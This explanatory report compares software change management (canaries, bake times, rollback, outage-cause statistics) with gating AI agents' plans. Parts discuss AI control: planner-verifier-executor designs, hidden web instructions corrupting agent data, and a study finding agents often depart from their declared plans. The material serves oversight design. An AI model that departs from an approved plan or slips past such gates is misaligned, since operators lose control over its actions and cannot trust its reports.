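# Staged Rollouts and Change Management in Software Operations as a Precedent for Gating AI-Generated Plans

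## What is a gate on a software change, and how does it resemble a gate on an AI's plan?

Change management, in software operations, is the practice of checking changes to a running computer system before and while they take effect. Companies that run large online services change them constantly. Klein, Betser and Monroe (2014), in *Making "Push on Green" a Reality*, reported that one Google service went from at most 20 releases a month in 2012 to 160 a month in 2014. Any release can break something that worked before, so operators make each change pass through a series of gates. A gate is a point where a change must pass a check, by a person or a machine, before it goes further. In a staged rollout, operators release a change to successively larger parts of a system, with a gate between stages.

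AI systems now write plans for other software to carry out, sometimes on the same live services that engineers update. Companies have begun to put gates on these plans that closely resemble the ones engineers put on code. Operators have published accounts of their releases and outages for well over a decade, and that experience may help predict how the newer gates will perform. How much of it applies depends on what each gate does, which is easiest to see by following a single change.

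### One change on 1,000 servers

An online shop might run its delivery-cost calculator on 1,000 identical servers, each handling an equal share of customers' requests. An engineer wants to replace the formula. Engineers call the system that customers use "production" and installing a new version there "deployment". This change is to code, but "change" covers any alteration to a running system, including its data, its infrastructure (the machines and networks underneath) and its configuration (the settings a program reads, such as a limit on requests per minute). Klein and colleagues count a configuration change as a rollout in its own right, with the same potential to cause failure.

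The engineer first submits the new formula to a colleague for review. At Amazon's cloud division this is the last human approval, according to an article by the engineer Clare Liguori that AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST. Every later step is automatic, so reviewers there check more than correctness. A sample checklist covers whether the change has tests, whether existing monitoring will cover it and whether the team can easily reverse it. Some organisations add a change advisory board, a group outside the delivery team that approves or rejects proposed changes.

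Automated tests come next. Unit tests check small pieces of the program in a simulated environment, and integration tests call the real interfaces from end to end. At AWS, a final test environment imitates production as closely as possible, including its alarms. Some faults still go undetected. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running), explains that test environments never match production exactly and that tests probably do not cover every scenario. Brooker (2022) likewise calls the real world "more complex and weirder" than the most ambitious testing programme.

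So the new formula goes to 10 of the 1,000 servers first, and the other 990 keep the old formula as the control. This is a canary release, which Google defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change together with its evaluation. Suppose the new code has a bug that makes 20% of requests fail. If the canary takes 1% of the traffic, the failure rate for the whole shop is 0.2%, compared with 20% if the code were deployed everywhere at once. (In Google's example, a 5% canary with the same bug gives a failure rate of 1%.) A faulty change's blast radius is the part of a system or its users that the change can harm. The canary reduces it a hundredfold here, but doesn't make the bug any less likely.

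A rise of 0.2 percentage points can be hidden by normal variation in a busy service, so operators have to measure the canary servers separately from the rest. AWS gives its smallest stage its own alarms for this reason. The canary must also be large enough for the comparison to be statistically meaningful.

The length of a stage matters as well as its size, because some faults emerge slowly or only under heavy load. Bake time is how long a stage runs under observation before the next one begins. The typical AWS pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that carries a change to production, waits at least an hour after each initial small stage. It also waits for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function, because an hour with little traffic may not reveal a fault. Amazon's *Going faster with continuous delivery* gives 3,000 good data points and no bad ones as another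 possible threshold.

If the 10 servers run without problems, the rollout widens, say to 100 servers, then 400, then all 1,000. AWS releases changes worldwide in the same staged way. The first wave goes to a region with few requests, to limit harm, and the second to a busy region, where customers are likely to use all of the new code. Later waves cover many regions in parallel. Between waves the pipeline pauses to see whether problems appear. The first pause lasts 12 hours or more, and later ones can be as short as two to four hours. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. An urgent security fix can go out faster, but very senior engineers scrutinise it and the team watches the deployment as it happens.

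If an alarm fires at any stage, the deployment system returns the affected servers to the version they ran before. This is called rollback, and at AWS it often starts before the on-call engineer has begun to look at the problem. Rollback does not always undo the effects of a change. Klein and colleagues describe a case in which engineers assumed that adding a column to a database was harmless. Rolling back the software then meant rolling back the database too, and the data in the new column was lost. Google's engineers responded by putting database changes one release ahead of the code that relies on them. In the shop, customers overcharged by a faulty formula still need refunds after the rollback.

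Engineers can deploy code before releasing it to customers. With a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without deploying new code, the engineer can install the new formula on all 1,000 servers while they continue to use the old one. Turning the flag on for 10 servers is the canary. AWS's *Implement change* points out that turning the flag off again removes the feature without a rollback. Klein and colleagues list nine steps for introducing a feature this way, from shipping it disabled to deleting the switch months later. But a flag is configuration, and changing it everywhere at once skips every stage, so AWS sends flag changes through the same kind of pipeline as code.

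### Gates before and during execution

Some of these gates come before the change reaches production and some come after. Review and board approval come before. So does plan approval, as in tools such as Terraform, where the tool lists the exact actions it will take on a company's infrastructure, someone approves the list, and the tool carries it out. Automated tests also come before, since they run the code without exposing customers to it. A change that fails at this stage does little harm beyond delay. All these checks are weak in the same way, because they rely on a description or a rehearsal of what the change will do.

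The canary, its alarms and the bake time are gates during execution. They measure what the change does to real requests, so they catch faults that no reviewer foresaw, but only after those faults have affected some customers. They also miss faults that don't affect anything the team chose to measure. If the new formula undercharges every parcel to Norway by 3%, for example, requests still succeed quickly, so the error rate and response time don't change. A reviewer who knows the tariff might spot that mistake in a minute, but would have little chance of noticing that the formula exhausts a server's memory after 40 minutes of load, which an hour of bake time would reveal.

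AWS also has a gate that checks the conditions around a change more than the change itself. Its pipelines will not start a deployment while a serious alarm is active, or outside the hours when engineers are available, unless a developer overrides the block.

### Gated execution of an AI's plan

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit records or send messages. Many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last. In gated execution, one system instead proposes a plan, and a person or another system evaluates it. An executor then carries out only what the evaluator approved, stopping at checkpoints where a person or system decides whether to continue.

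*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the arrangement as a design pattern. A planner, typically a powerful model, turns a request into a structured list of steps. A human or automated verifier inspects the list before anything runs. An automated verifier uses a different model or prompt from the planner's, to reduce the risk that both make the same mistake. The executor then takes one step at a time and should have only the tools needed for that step. Fixing the plan before the agent reads any outside material also improves security, because an instruction hidden in a web page cannot add a step, although it can still corrupt the data passed between steps.

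The separation of roles also has a source in AI safety theory. Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for giving consequential tasks to an "open agency" rather than a single opaque agent that plans and acts for its own goals. In an open agency, generative models produce many alternative plans, independent critics help select among them, task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, and separate monitors guide its revision. Drexler argued that this design would be more fault-tolerant, with imperfectly aligned models failing less badly, because a plan that one component must hand to another can be inspected, and tasks with fixed budgets and deadlines leave less room for harm. Very capable AI systems could fill any or all of these roles, so it is unclear how independent the critics would be in practice. Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative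 AI* uses the same term for a more ambitious alignment scheme, which the research programme Safeguarded AI had largely superseded by March 2024.

Google already gates an AI agent's proposed fixes in production. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that responds first when an alarm fires, works out a probable cause and proposes a remedy, such as moving traffic away from a failing group of servers. AI Operator cannot apply the remedy itself, so it submits the proposal to a second system, the Actuation Agent. The Actuation Agent turns the proposal into a concrete plan, predicts the result in a dry run that changes nothing, confirms that an incident is open and checks for conflicting actions. For minor incidents the plan can then go ahead, but if the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the Actuation Agent holds it until an engineer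 approves it. If the alarm has not cleared within a set period after execution, AI Operator investigates again and proposes something else. Engineers can pause all such actions at once with a "red button". Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents, and *AI in SRE* includes one in which the agent diagnosed the wrong cause and failed to fix the problem.

The resemblance to software gates is deliberate. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's shorter announcement of that whitepaper, says agents must meet security, safety and privacy requirements, just as existing systems and people must.

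Microsoft's *Run Modes*, in the documentation for the Azure SRE Agent, a comparable product, describes a simpler gate. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting an application with 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and an administrator clicks Approve or Deny. This gate covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without approval unless the customer sets further rules.

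The roles match as follows.

| Software release | AI's plan | Shared function | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Plan generator | Proposes what to do | An author submits the finished change; a plan may leave details for the executor to settle |
| Reviewer or change advisory board | Evaluator | Approves or rejects before execution | A code reviewer reads the code that will run; an evaluator may read only a description in words |
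| Deployment system | Executor | Carries out what passed the gate | A deployment system installs a fixed package; a language model may depart from its plan |
| Canary | Checkpoint | Stops execution if early results are bad | A canary tries the whole change on part of the system; a checkpoint often follows part of the plan on the whole target |

AWS builds each software package so that nobody can alter it afterwards, and verifies this with a checksum, a number computed from the contents. There is no such assurance that an executor that is itself a language model will carry out a plan as approved. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports on three models that wrote plans and then worked through them freely, on tests that included web browsing, software repair and chores in a simulated home. Depending on the model and the test, between 12% and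 68% of runs completed the planned steps in order, and the share generally fell as plans grew longer. The scoring was lenient because it allowed extra actions between the planned steps, which an executor bound to an approved plan may not add. The models were lightweight, and stronger ones may do better. Executors built to enforce the plan's structure kept to it by design, and in the simulated home they raised the success rate from 48% to 92%.

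A canary also differs from a checkpoint in that it leaves most of the system unchanged, so the changed part can be compared with the rest. After the third step of a ten-step plan, there may be nothing unchanged to compare with. AI Operator waits to see whether an alarm clears, which means comparing the system before and after. Google's canarying chapter calls this method risky because so much else varies with time.

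A true canary is possible for some AI changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes one for agents that modify themselves. Operators freeze the update, audit it, run it with limited traffic or permissions, and make it permanent only if it meets criteria they set beforehand. That may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For an agent that edits records or triggers outside processes, the paper leans towards human approval or a shadow trial instead of live execution, and it warns that restoring the old configuration cannot undo some effects outside the system.

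Whether the software record is a sound precedent therefore depends on which faults each gate catches and whether it would catch the same faults in an AI's plan. A gate that works for software may not work for a plan. A canary on 10 servers would expose a delivery formula that crashes, probably within minutes. But suppose an AI plans to copy the shop's customer records to a new database and delete the old one. An evaluator could question the deletion in advance, and a checkpoint after the copy could halt the plan if the copy was bad, but a checkpoint after the deletion would be too late to save the records.

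## What share of outages is caused by changes?

Published estimates of the share of outages caused by changes range from about a third to about 70%. The highest comes from Google, and other authors often repeat it. The share is uncertain because researchers have worked from different records and disagreed about what counts as a cause and as a change. If most outages do start with a change, gates that check changes could prevent most outages, but how many they prevent also depends on how many faulty changes they stop, and there is much less evidence about that.

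### Where the 70% figure comes from

The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, written by the founder of the company's reliability team, states that roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. It gives no data or citation for this figure. The chapter recommends progressive rollouts, fast detection of problems and safe rollback.

Better support came later, in *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to Google's follow-up workbook. The appendix draws on a sample of thousands of Google's post-incident reports, or postmortems, from 2010 to 2017, which use a standard template to record what triggered each outage. Releases of new program versions ("binary pushes") triggered 37% of outages and releases of new configurations triggered 31%, a total of 68%, which is close to the earlier figure. Changes in user behaviour came next at 9%, and hardware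 was last of the eight triggers listed, at 2%.

This is reasonable evidence about Google, with some gaps. The appendix gives neither the exact number of reports nor the method of choosing them. It also lists only the "top eight" triggers, yet their percentages add up to 100. Thousands of outages seem unlikely to have had almost no other triggers, so Google probably calculated the percentages within the top eight alone. If so, the share for all outages would be lower. For example, if the top eight covered 90% of outages, program and configuration releases would account for 61% of all outages.

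Others drop some of these limits when they repeat the number. Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, still presents the 70% as a finding about Google's own incidents. Rutkowski (2025), in *Understanding IT System Failures*, a thesis from the same group, gives it as the share for system outages in general. One company's records cannot support that general claim, particularly one with unusually automated releases and a great deal of spare hardware.

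### Trigger and root cause

A trigger is the event that sets off an outage, and a root cause is the underlying fault that made the outage possible. Suppose the online shop's engineers raise a limit on requests per minute, and the extra load exposes a memory leak that has been in the code for a year. The trigger is a configuration change and the root cause is a software bug. Both descriptions are correct, but a study that allows one label per outage can include only one of them.

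Google published separate tables of outage triggers and root causes. Releases triggered about two thirds of the outages in the first table. In the second, software accounts for 41% of root causes, failures in the development process for 20%, complex system behaviour for 17% and deployment planning for 7%. A reader who saw only the root causes might conclude that releases were a minor problem.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, counted root causes at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Between March and September 2018, software bugs caused 112 high-severity incidents, about 40% of the total. This figure is not directly comparable with Google's 68%, because some of the bugs were probably old, and a change to a setting or a network can cause an outage without any software bug. Many of the bugs, however, arrived with updates. About a fifth of the 112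 incidents involved conflicting assumptions about the format of data. In a typical case, a service that used to answer an unsuccessful search with an empty list returns an error after an update, and the programs that depend on it break. A study of triggers would count that as a change.

Outages often have no single root cause. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues looked for every contributing factor in 2,051 high-impact incidents across 468 Azure services. The work took more than four person-years, partly because the team read the engineers' discussions and questioned the engineers where the reports were unclear. The incidents had about 3.6 factors on average. In one, a single customer sent 60 times the load a service could handle, and the original report listed load as the cause. But the service also had no per-customer request limit and failed to release resources after errors, and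 nobody had set up an alarm for the early symptoms. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the outage.

A bug in a code change contributed to 25% of these incidents, compared with 7% for latent bugs, which had been in the system for some time. Problems with deploying code or configuration contributed to 20%. Because one incident may have both a bug in a code change and a deployment problem, the share with at least one of them is between 25% and 45%. Some errors in writing configuration belong to neither category.

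Dogga and colleagues also checked 1,241 reports that Microsoft's engineers had labelled and found that 29% of the labels were wrong. Google's percentages are based on similar labels, and Google gives no error rate for them. A difference of a few percentage points between two such studies therefore means little.

The same outages can give quite different results depending on whether a study counts what triggered them or what caused them. In *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, another of the Delft theses, Aldea (2025) examined 301 reports from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection. The most common causes were code defects (28%) and lack of capacity (26%), while software changes triggered 162 of the incidents, or 54%. (The thesis's discussion gives 56%, without explaining the difference.) A language model assigned the labels, with an accuracy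 of just over 80% on 34 reports that Aldea had labelled by hand, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

### Public reports and unknown causes

Researchers at Google and Microsoft can read their companies' internal outage reports. Most other researchers depend on what companies choose to publish, which often leaves out the cause of the outage.

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) was the largest early study of this kind. The researchers searched the web for outages at each of 32 popular services, including Gmail, Dropbox and Netflix, in every month from 2009 to 2015, and read the first 30 results of each search. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports on 597 outages. At least four of them reviewed each outage and assigned it whichever of 13 causes the sources stated. Upgrades were the most common of these causes, with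 54 outages, followed by network problems with 52, bugs with 51 and configuration with 34.

In the study by Gunawi and colleagues, upgrades make up 16% of all cause labels and configuration 10%, but one outage could have several labels. A 2014 Azure outage had four because it began during an upgrade, involved a configuration change across the whole infrastructure, included an operator's mistake, and exposed a bug. Counting the seven outages with both upgrade and configuration labels only once, 81 outages had at least one of the two, or 33% of the 242 outages with a known cause.

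The other 355 had no known cause. If none of those involved an upgrade or a configuration problem, the share for all 597 outages would be 14%. If all of them did, it would be 73%. Both extremes are implausible, but the wide range shows how uncertain any estimate from the public record is. The two labels also don't correspond exactly to changes. The upgrade label includes work on a power substation, for example, and some of the configuration problems were files that a bug or a restart had corrupted. Some outages in which new code overloaded a service may be counted only under the "load" label.

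Rutkowski's thesis had the same difficulty with a larger sample. It covers 7,804 VOID reports from 2014 to 2022, but only 2,323 described an unplanned fault clearly enough to classify. A language model assigned each report one main cause, and it attributed 32% of the usable reports to misconfiguration or failed deployment. Aldea's 54% comes from the same database. About nine tenths of Aldea's reports date from 2022, the last year Rutkowski covers, and Aldea kept only the longer ones, but the difference in labels probably explains more of the gap. Rutkowski's model had to put a faulty release under either deployment or software bugs, whereas Aldea's could record a code defect and also note that a deployment had introduced it.

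Bunschoten's thesis allows a rough comparison between Google's public and internal reports. Of 979 public reports on Google's service status pages, Bunschoten kept the 258 that used the term "root cause", and 56 of those gave no cause that could be classified. Overload was the most common category with 57 reports, followed by code defects with 53, configuration errors with 44 and incompatible software versions with 10. Code, configuration and version problems together account for 107 reports, which is 41% of the 258 and 53% of those with a clear cause. Both figures are below the 68% in Google's internal analysis. The gap may reflect differences in the years and products covered, and the fact that Bunschoten classified root causes. Judging by the wording of the reports, about 78% of the 107 incidents appeared soon after the fault was introduced. The rest may have been older defects that something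 else set off.

Public reports also skew towards large outages at well-known services, as Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge. A canary that harms 1% of users for ten minutes before an automatic rollback will probably get no news story and perhaps no public report. The public record therefore probably underrepresents faulty changes that gates contained, relative to those that got through.

### What counts as a change

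Including or excluding configuration changes affects the share most. Without them, Google's share would fall from 68% to 37%. They made up about a fifth of the change-related incidents in Aldea's sample, so excluding them would reduce the share there from 54% to about 43%. There is a good case for including them, as Klein and colleagues do.

Google's introductory chapter uses a broader definition still, at one point treating a new type of user traffic as a change. Adding the 9% of outages that changes in user behaviour triggered would bring Google's total to 77%, but no gate on engineers' changes could have stopped those outages. Changes at suppliers are harder to classify. Rutkowski attributed 30% of usable reports to the failure of an outside service, and some of those failures presumably began with a change by the supplier. The supplier might have caught such a change with a canary, but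 the customer who wrote the report could not have.

The causes of outages also vary with the kind of organisation. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports surveys by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. Among 96 operators who named the primary cause of their data centre's latest serious outage, 45% said power. Hardware accounted for only 2% in Google's analysis, but Google counted outages of services, which can often keep running when one building loses power.

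Changes have a larger role in the Uptime survey results for networks and software. Of 122 respondents with major network outages, 41% named configuration or change management failures as one of the most common causes. For outages of IT systems and software, it was 51% of 74 respondents. Respondents could choose up to three causes, so these figures don't establish what share of outages changes caused.

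Donnellan and colleagues also asked how human error had contributed to outages, and 59% of 199 respondents said that staff failing to follow procedures was one of the main ways. In a separate question, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in a serious outage within three years. Gunawi and colleagues put human error at 4%, but they applied that label only when a public source mentioned a mistake. An outage that began when an engineer skipped a canary would count as a failure to follow procedure in the Uptime survey and as a binary push in Google's analysis. The Uptime answer is more useful to someone designing a gate, because the problem in that case was that the engineer could bypass the canary.

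A count of outages gives small and large ones equal weight. *Incidents*, an engineer's analysis of outage triggers, instead ranks outages by their effect on customers and attributes about a third of the total impact to changes.

| Source | Outages examined | Share linked to changes | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of internal reports, 2010–2017 | 68% | Releases of programs or configuration that triggered an outage |
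| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 public outages with a known cause, 2009–2015 | 33% | Upgrades and configuration problems |
| Dogga and colleagues | 2,051 high-impact Azure incidents | 25–45% | Bugs in code changes and deployment problems, as contributing factors |
| Aldea | 301 public reports, 2022–2024 | 54% | Software changes, including updates by third parties |
| Bunschoten | 258 public Google reports | 41% | Code defects, configuration errors and version conflicts, some of them old |
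| Rutkowski | 2,323 public reports with a usable cause, 2014–2022 | 32% | Misconfiguration or failed deployment as the single main cause |

The two highest figures come from the two sources that recorded the triggering change separately from the root cause. A gate on changes could have stopped the trigger, so these figures are the better guide. They suggest that changes set off at least half of the outages at large online services. The 70% figure is plausible for Google but could be far too high for a company that owns one data centre with unreliable power.

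### Why the share does not measure a gate

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 20 outages, 14 of which result from changes. Changes then cause 70% of outages, but only 0.14% of changes, or about one in 700, cause an outage. Someone who hears only one of these figures might conclude that changes are reckless (from the 70%) or that they hardly need checking (from the 0.14%).

The second number is close to the change failure rate, which the DORA research programme tracks in its surveys of software teams. The change failure rate is usually higher because it also counts changes that a team had to reverse or repair without a full outage.

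Frequent changes also make it harder to identify the cause of an outage. A company that makes 10,000 changes a year averages more than one an hour, so even a power failure will usually come soon after some change. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a change caused an outage, and the evidence is stronger if reversing the change ends the outage or if only the servers with the new version failed.

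Neither percentage measures how well a gate works. Let *E* be the number of faulty changes that pass the gate and cause outages, *C* the number of faulty changes it catches, and *O* the number of outages with other causes.

- Share of outages caused by changes = *E* / (*E* + *O*)
- Share of faulty changes that the gate catches = *C* / (*C* + *E*)

The first formula does not include *C*, so in the example, where *E* is 14 and *O* is 6, the share of outages is 70% however many faulty changes the gate caught. Its catch rate would be zero if it caught none, 86% if it caught 86, and 98% if it caught 686. The 0.14% has the same weakness, because it could reflect either an excellent gate or careful engineers who rarely submit a faulty change.

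The share of outages caused by changes can rise even when a gate improves. Suppose a better canary cuts the outages from changes from 14 to 7, and in the same year new backup generators cut the other outages from 6 to 1. The company now has 8 outages instead of 20, but the share caused by changes has risen from 70% to 88%.

Liu and colleagues found that mistakes in configuration files caused few incidents at Azure, although such mistakes are common elsewhere. They attributed this to Microsoft's tools, which remove many kinds of bug before release. If that is right, the low number is a sign that the tools work, but someone looking only at the causes of outages might take it as a reason to drop them.

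Studies of outages can still show where gates are missing or weak. Dogga and colleagues found that missing tests contributed to 17% of incidents and that inadequate health measurements during code deployment contributed to 9%. The most common pair of factors, present in 15% of incidents, was a bug in a code change and a missing alarm. These numbers help teams decide what to fix first, but they mostly leave out faults that a gate stopped early, because those seldom lead to a post-incident report.

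To measure how well a gate works, an operator would need records of every change that reached it, including the harmless ones. In the example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 changes were faulty enough to cause an outage and the gate stopped 300 changes in all.

| | Faulty changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the gate | 86 | 214 | 300 |
| Allowed through | 14 | 9,686 | 9,700 |
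| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This gate catches 86% of faulty changes and wrongly stops about 2% of sound ones. Both rates matter, because a gate that stopped every change would catch every fault. Outage studies cover only the 14% of faulty changes that the gate misses, and at best they give some description of those changes.

The 86 is the hardest number to obtain. A change that a reviewer rejects never runs, so nobody can be sure it would have caused an outage. A canary gives better evidence because the change has run on real requests, although a few of its alarms will be due to chance. Operators can submit changes with known faults, where they can do no damage, and count how many the gate stops. They can also introduce the gate first for randomly chosen teams and compare their outages per 10,000 changes with those of the other teams. The same methods would work for an AI's plans. For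 an agent like Google's AI Operator, the record would have to include every plan it proposed, whether the second system or an engineer stopped it, and whether the plan would have made the incident worse.

For a canary, the operator also needs to record how much harm each escaped fault did. A fault that breaks every request on 1% of traffic for 30 minutes causes about as many failed requests as 18 seconds of total failure. If that incident and a 30-minute failure of the whole service each count as one outage, the figures don't show the canary's main benefit.

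## How does a canary release decide whether a change is safe?

A canary release runs the old and new versions side by side and treats the change as safe if the new version does not perform noticeably worse. A pass means only that the team saw no large difference in what it measured, among the requests the canary handled. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the two groups of requests were, which measurements the team chose and how many requests there were.

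Google and Netflix have both automated the comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google tool, CAS, that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) presents an open-source tool that the two companies developed from Netflix's internal one.

### Choosing the two groups

In the online shop, the simplest comparison, between the 10 servers with the new delivery formula and the 990 with the old one, could make the new formula look worse just because the 10 have recently restarted. A freshly started program often runs slowly until it has refilled its cache, a store of recently used data. With Kayenta, the operator leaves the main servers out of the comparison and starts two small groups, typically of three servers each, at the same time. One group (the canary) runs the new version and the other (the baseline)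 runs the old, and each gets the same small share of traffic.

Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, suggest testing this arrangement by running the same version in both groups. The canary should always pass, so a failure points to a flaw in the analysis. They also recommend testing a deliberately faulty version, which should fail.

Even well-matched groups can affect each other. If the new formula overloads a database that all the servers share, the old servers slow down too, and the comparison may show no difference. Google's canarying chapter therefore recommends also checking absolute limits, such as the service's reliability targets. It strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. Some changes, including many AI-generated plans, have no second group to compare with.

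A change to one program can also harm another. For a new version of a website's front end, for example, CAS can compare the new front ends with the old ones, and separately compare the back-end servers that receive requests from each group.

### From measurements to a verdict

The team next chooses its metrics, the measurements used to compare the groups. Good metrics stay steady while a service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't, and Davidovič and Beyer found them surprisingly rare. Google's chapter suggests ranking the candidates by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Failed requests and slow responses rank high, while processor use ranks lower because it can rise without affecting any customer. A metric can also mislead if it covers too long a period. For example, an hourly error count for a 30-minute canary includes errors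 from before the canary began.

With CAS, the deployment tool sets up the canary and then requests an evaluation, specifying the two groups and the period to compare. CAS needs at least five minutes of data. For each metric, it applies a statistical test to both groups' measurements over time. One option is Student's t-test, which checks whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce. Others are rules of thumb that imitate how a person would compare two graphs. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. CAS returns only a pass or fail, without a probability, and the deployment tool then continues, reverses the change or alerts an engineer.

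Kayenta's default method is more elaborate. It uses the Mann-Whitney U test, according to *How canary judgment works*, part of the manual for Spinnaker, the deployment system that includes Kayenta. The test ranks all the measurements from both groups together and checks whether those from one group tend to rank higher. It does not assume that the data follow a bell curve, so it suits response times, where a few requests are often far slower than the rest.

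From the test, Kayenta calculates a 98% confidence interval for the typical difference between the groups. It flags a metric only if the whole interval lies outside a band extending a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero. If the canary seems to be 40 milliseconds slower, the band runs from -10 to +10 milliseconds. An interval of 15 to 65 milliseconds would then count as a real slowdown, but an interval of 5 to 75 would not. The team can also set a minimum size for differences that matter. Noisy data make a change more likely to pass, even when the estimated difference exceeds that minimum. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, which is over the team's limit of 20%, but the canary passes because the data are too noisy.

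Kayenta then combines the metrics into a score from 0 to 100, based on the share that passed. If the score is high, the rollout continues. If it is low, the change is rolled back, and the team can send marginal cases to a person. Averaging can hide a serious fault, because the score is still 95 if one of 20 equally weighted metrics fails. Teams can guard against this by marking a metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the score to zero. Missing data can also hide faults. A team may set Kayenta to treat missing error counts as zero, which is sensible if the service reports error counts only when errors occur, but a canary that had stopped reporting would then appear error-free.

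### How many requests a canary needs

A canary can detect a severe fault very quickly. If 20% of requests fail on the new version and almost none on the old, a few dozen requests are enough. Smaller faults take far more. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's requests normally fail and the new formula raises this to 0.2%. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

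where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of an alarm when the versions are equally good. For 5%, it is 1.96. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting the fault if it exists, and for 80% it is 0.84. The result is about 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or 23,500 requests in each group. Even then, the canary misses the doubled error rate one time in five.

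If each server handles one request a second, the 10 canary servers need 39 minutes to reach 23,500 requests. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, they would need six and a half hours. A small fresh baseline makes the comparison fairer but slower. Using all 990 old servers as the control instead would reduce the canary's requirement to about 15,700 requests, or 26 minutes at the daytime rate. The formula assumes that requests fail independently, but real failures often come in bursts, so a canary usually needs more data than this.

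Rare faults are much harder to find. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a canary of 10,000 requests:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A canary that sees no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is about e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 requests, the bound is 0.03%. A failure rate that high would still mean over 1,000 failures an hour across the whole shop, at 1,000 requests a second. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require 300,000 requests without a failure, which would take the 10 servers more than eight hours.

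That calculation applies only if there are no other failures. If the normal failure rate is 0.1%, the rare fault raises it to 0.101%, and detecting that increase takes about 158 million requests in each group, or six months on 10 servers. In practice, the canary can find such a fault only if the fault leaves a distinctive trace, such as an error message that the old version never produced.

Kayenta compares measurements taken at intervals, such as the error rate in each minute, rather than individual requests. Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 measurements per metric, so an analysis can take several hours. On a service with little traffic, even 50 measurements may cover too few requests to reveal a small fault.

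### The cost of checking many metrics

Measuring more metrics gives a canary more chances to catch a fault, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. The table below shows the chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless change, if a significant difference in either direction on any metric counts as an alarm. The last column shows how many requests per group are needed to detect the shop's rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power.

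| Significance level for each metric | 1 metric | 12 metrics | 50 metrics | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 92% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 39% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 51,000 |

The calculation treats the metrics as independent, but many are not. Slow responses and high processor use often occur together, for example, so the true chances of a false alarm are somewhat lower. Even so, at the usual 5% significance level, a canary with 50 metrics would still stop many safe changes. A stricter level fixes this but requires a longer canary. Testing the same metric repeatedly while the canary runs has a similar effect to adding metrics, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

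False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is low, because most changes are sound. Of the 10,000 changes in the earlier example, 100 were faulty. A canary with one metric, 80% power and a 5% significance level would stop 80 of them. It would also stop 495 of the 9,900 sound changes, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

An engineer who has seen several false alarms may well ignore the next one. At Google, users have ignored a CAS failure and pushed a broken release. Davidovič and Beyer attribute this largely to mistrust of complex automation, and they responded by adding plain explanations of each verdict.

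CAS also reduces false alarms by learning from past releases. When a team has not chosen its own tests, CAS may run dozens, and it ignores those that usually fail during similar changes to the same program. But if an engineer keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, CAS eventually treats the anomaly as normal and stops flagging it.

### Waves and bake times at Amazon

Once the canary passes, the rollout widens in waves of regions. Most AWS regions contain several availability zones, which can fail independently. In 2020, AWS had 24 regions and 76 zones. Releasing to them one at a time would have been safest but could have taken weeks, so a sample pipeline groups them as follows.

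| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum bake time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One busy region | 2–4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions in parallel | 2–4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions in parallel | 2–4 hours |
| 5 | The remaining regions | 2–4 hours |

Within each region, the change reaches only one zone, or one smaller partition of the service, at a time. Each deployment starts with a "one-box" stage, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. The deployment system then replaces at most 33% of the servers in a region at once. Some teams replace as little as 5% at a time, but still roll back 33% at a time if something goes wrong.

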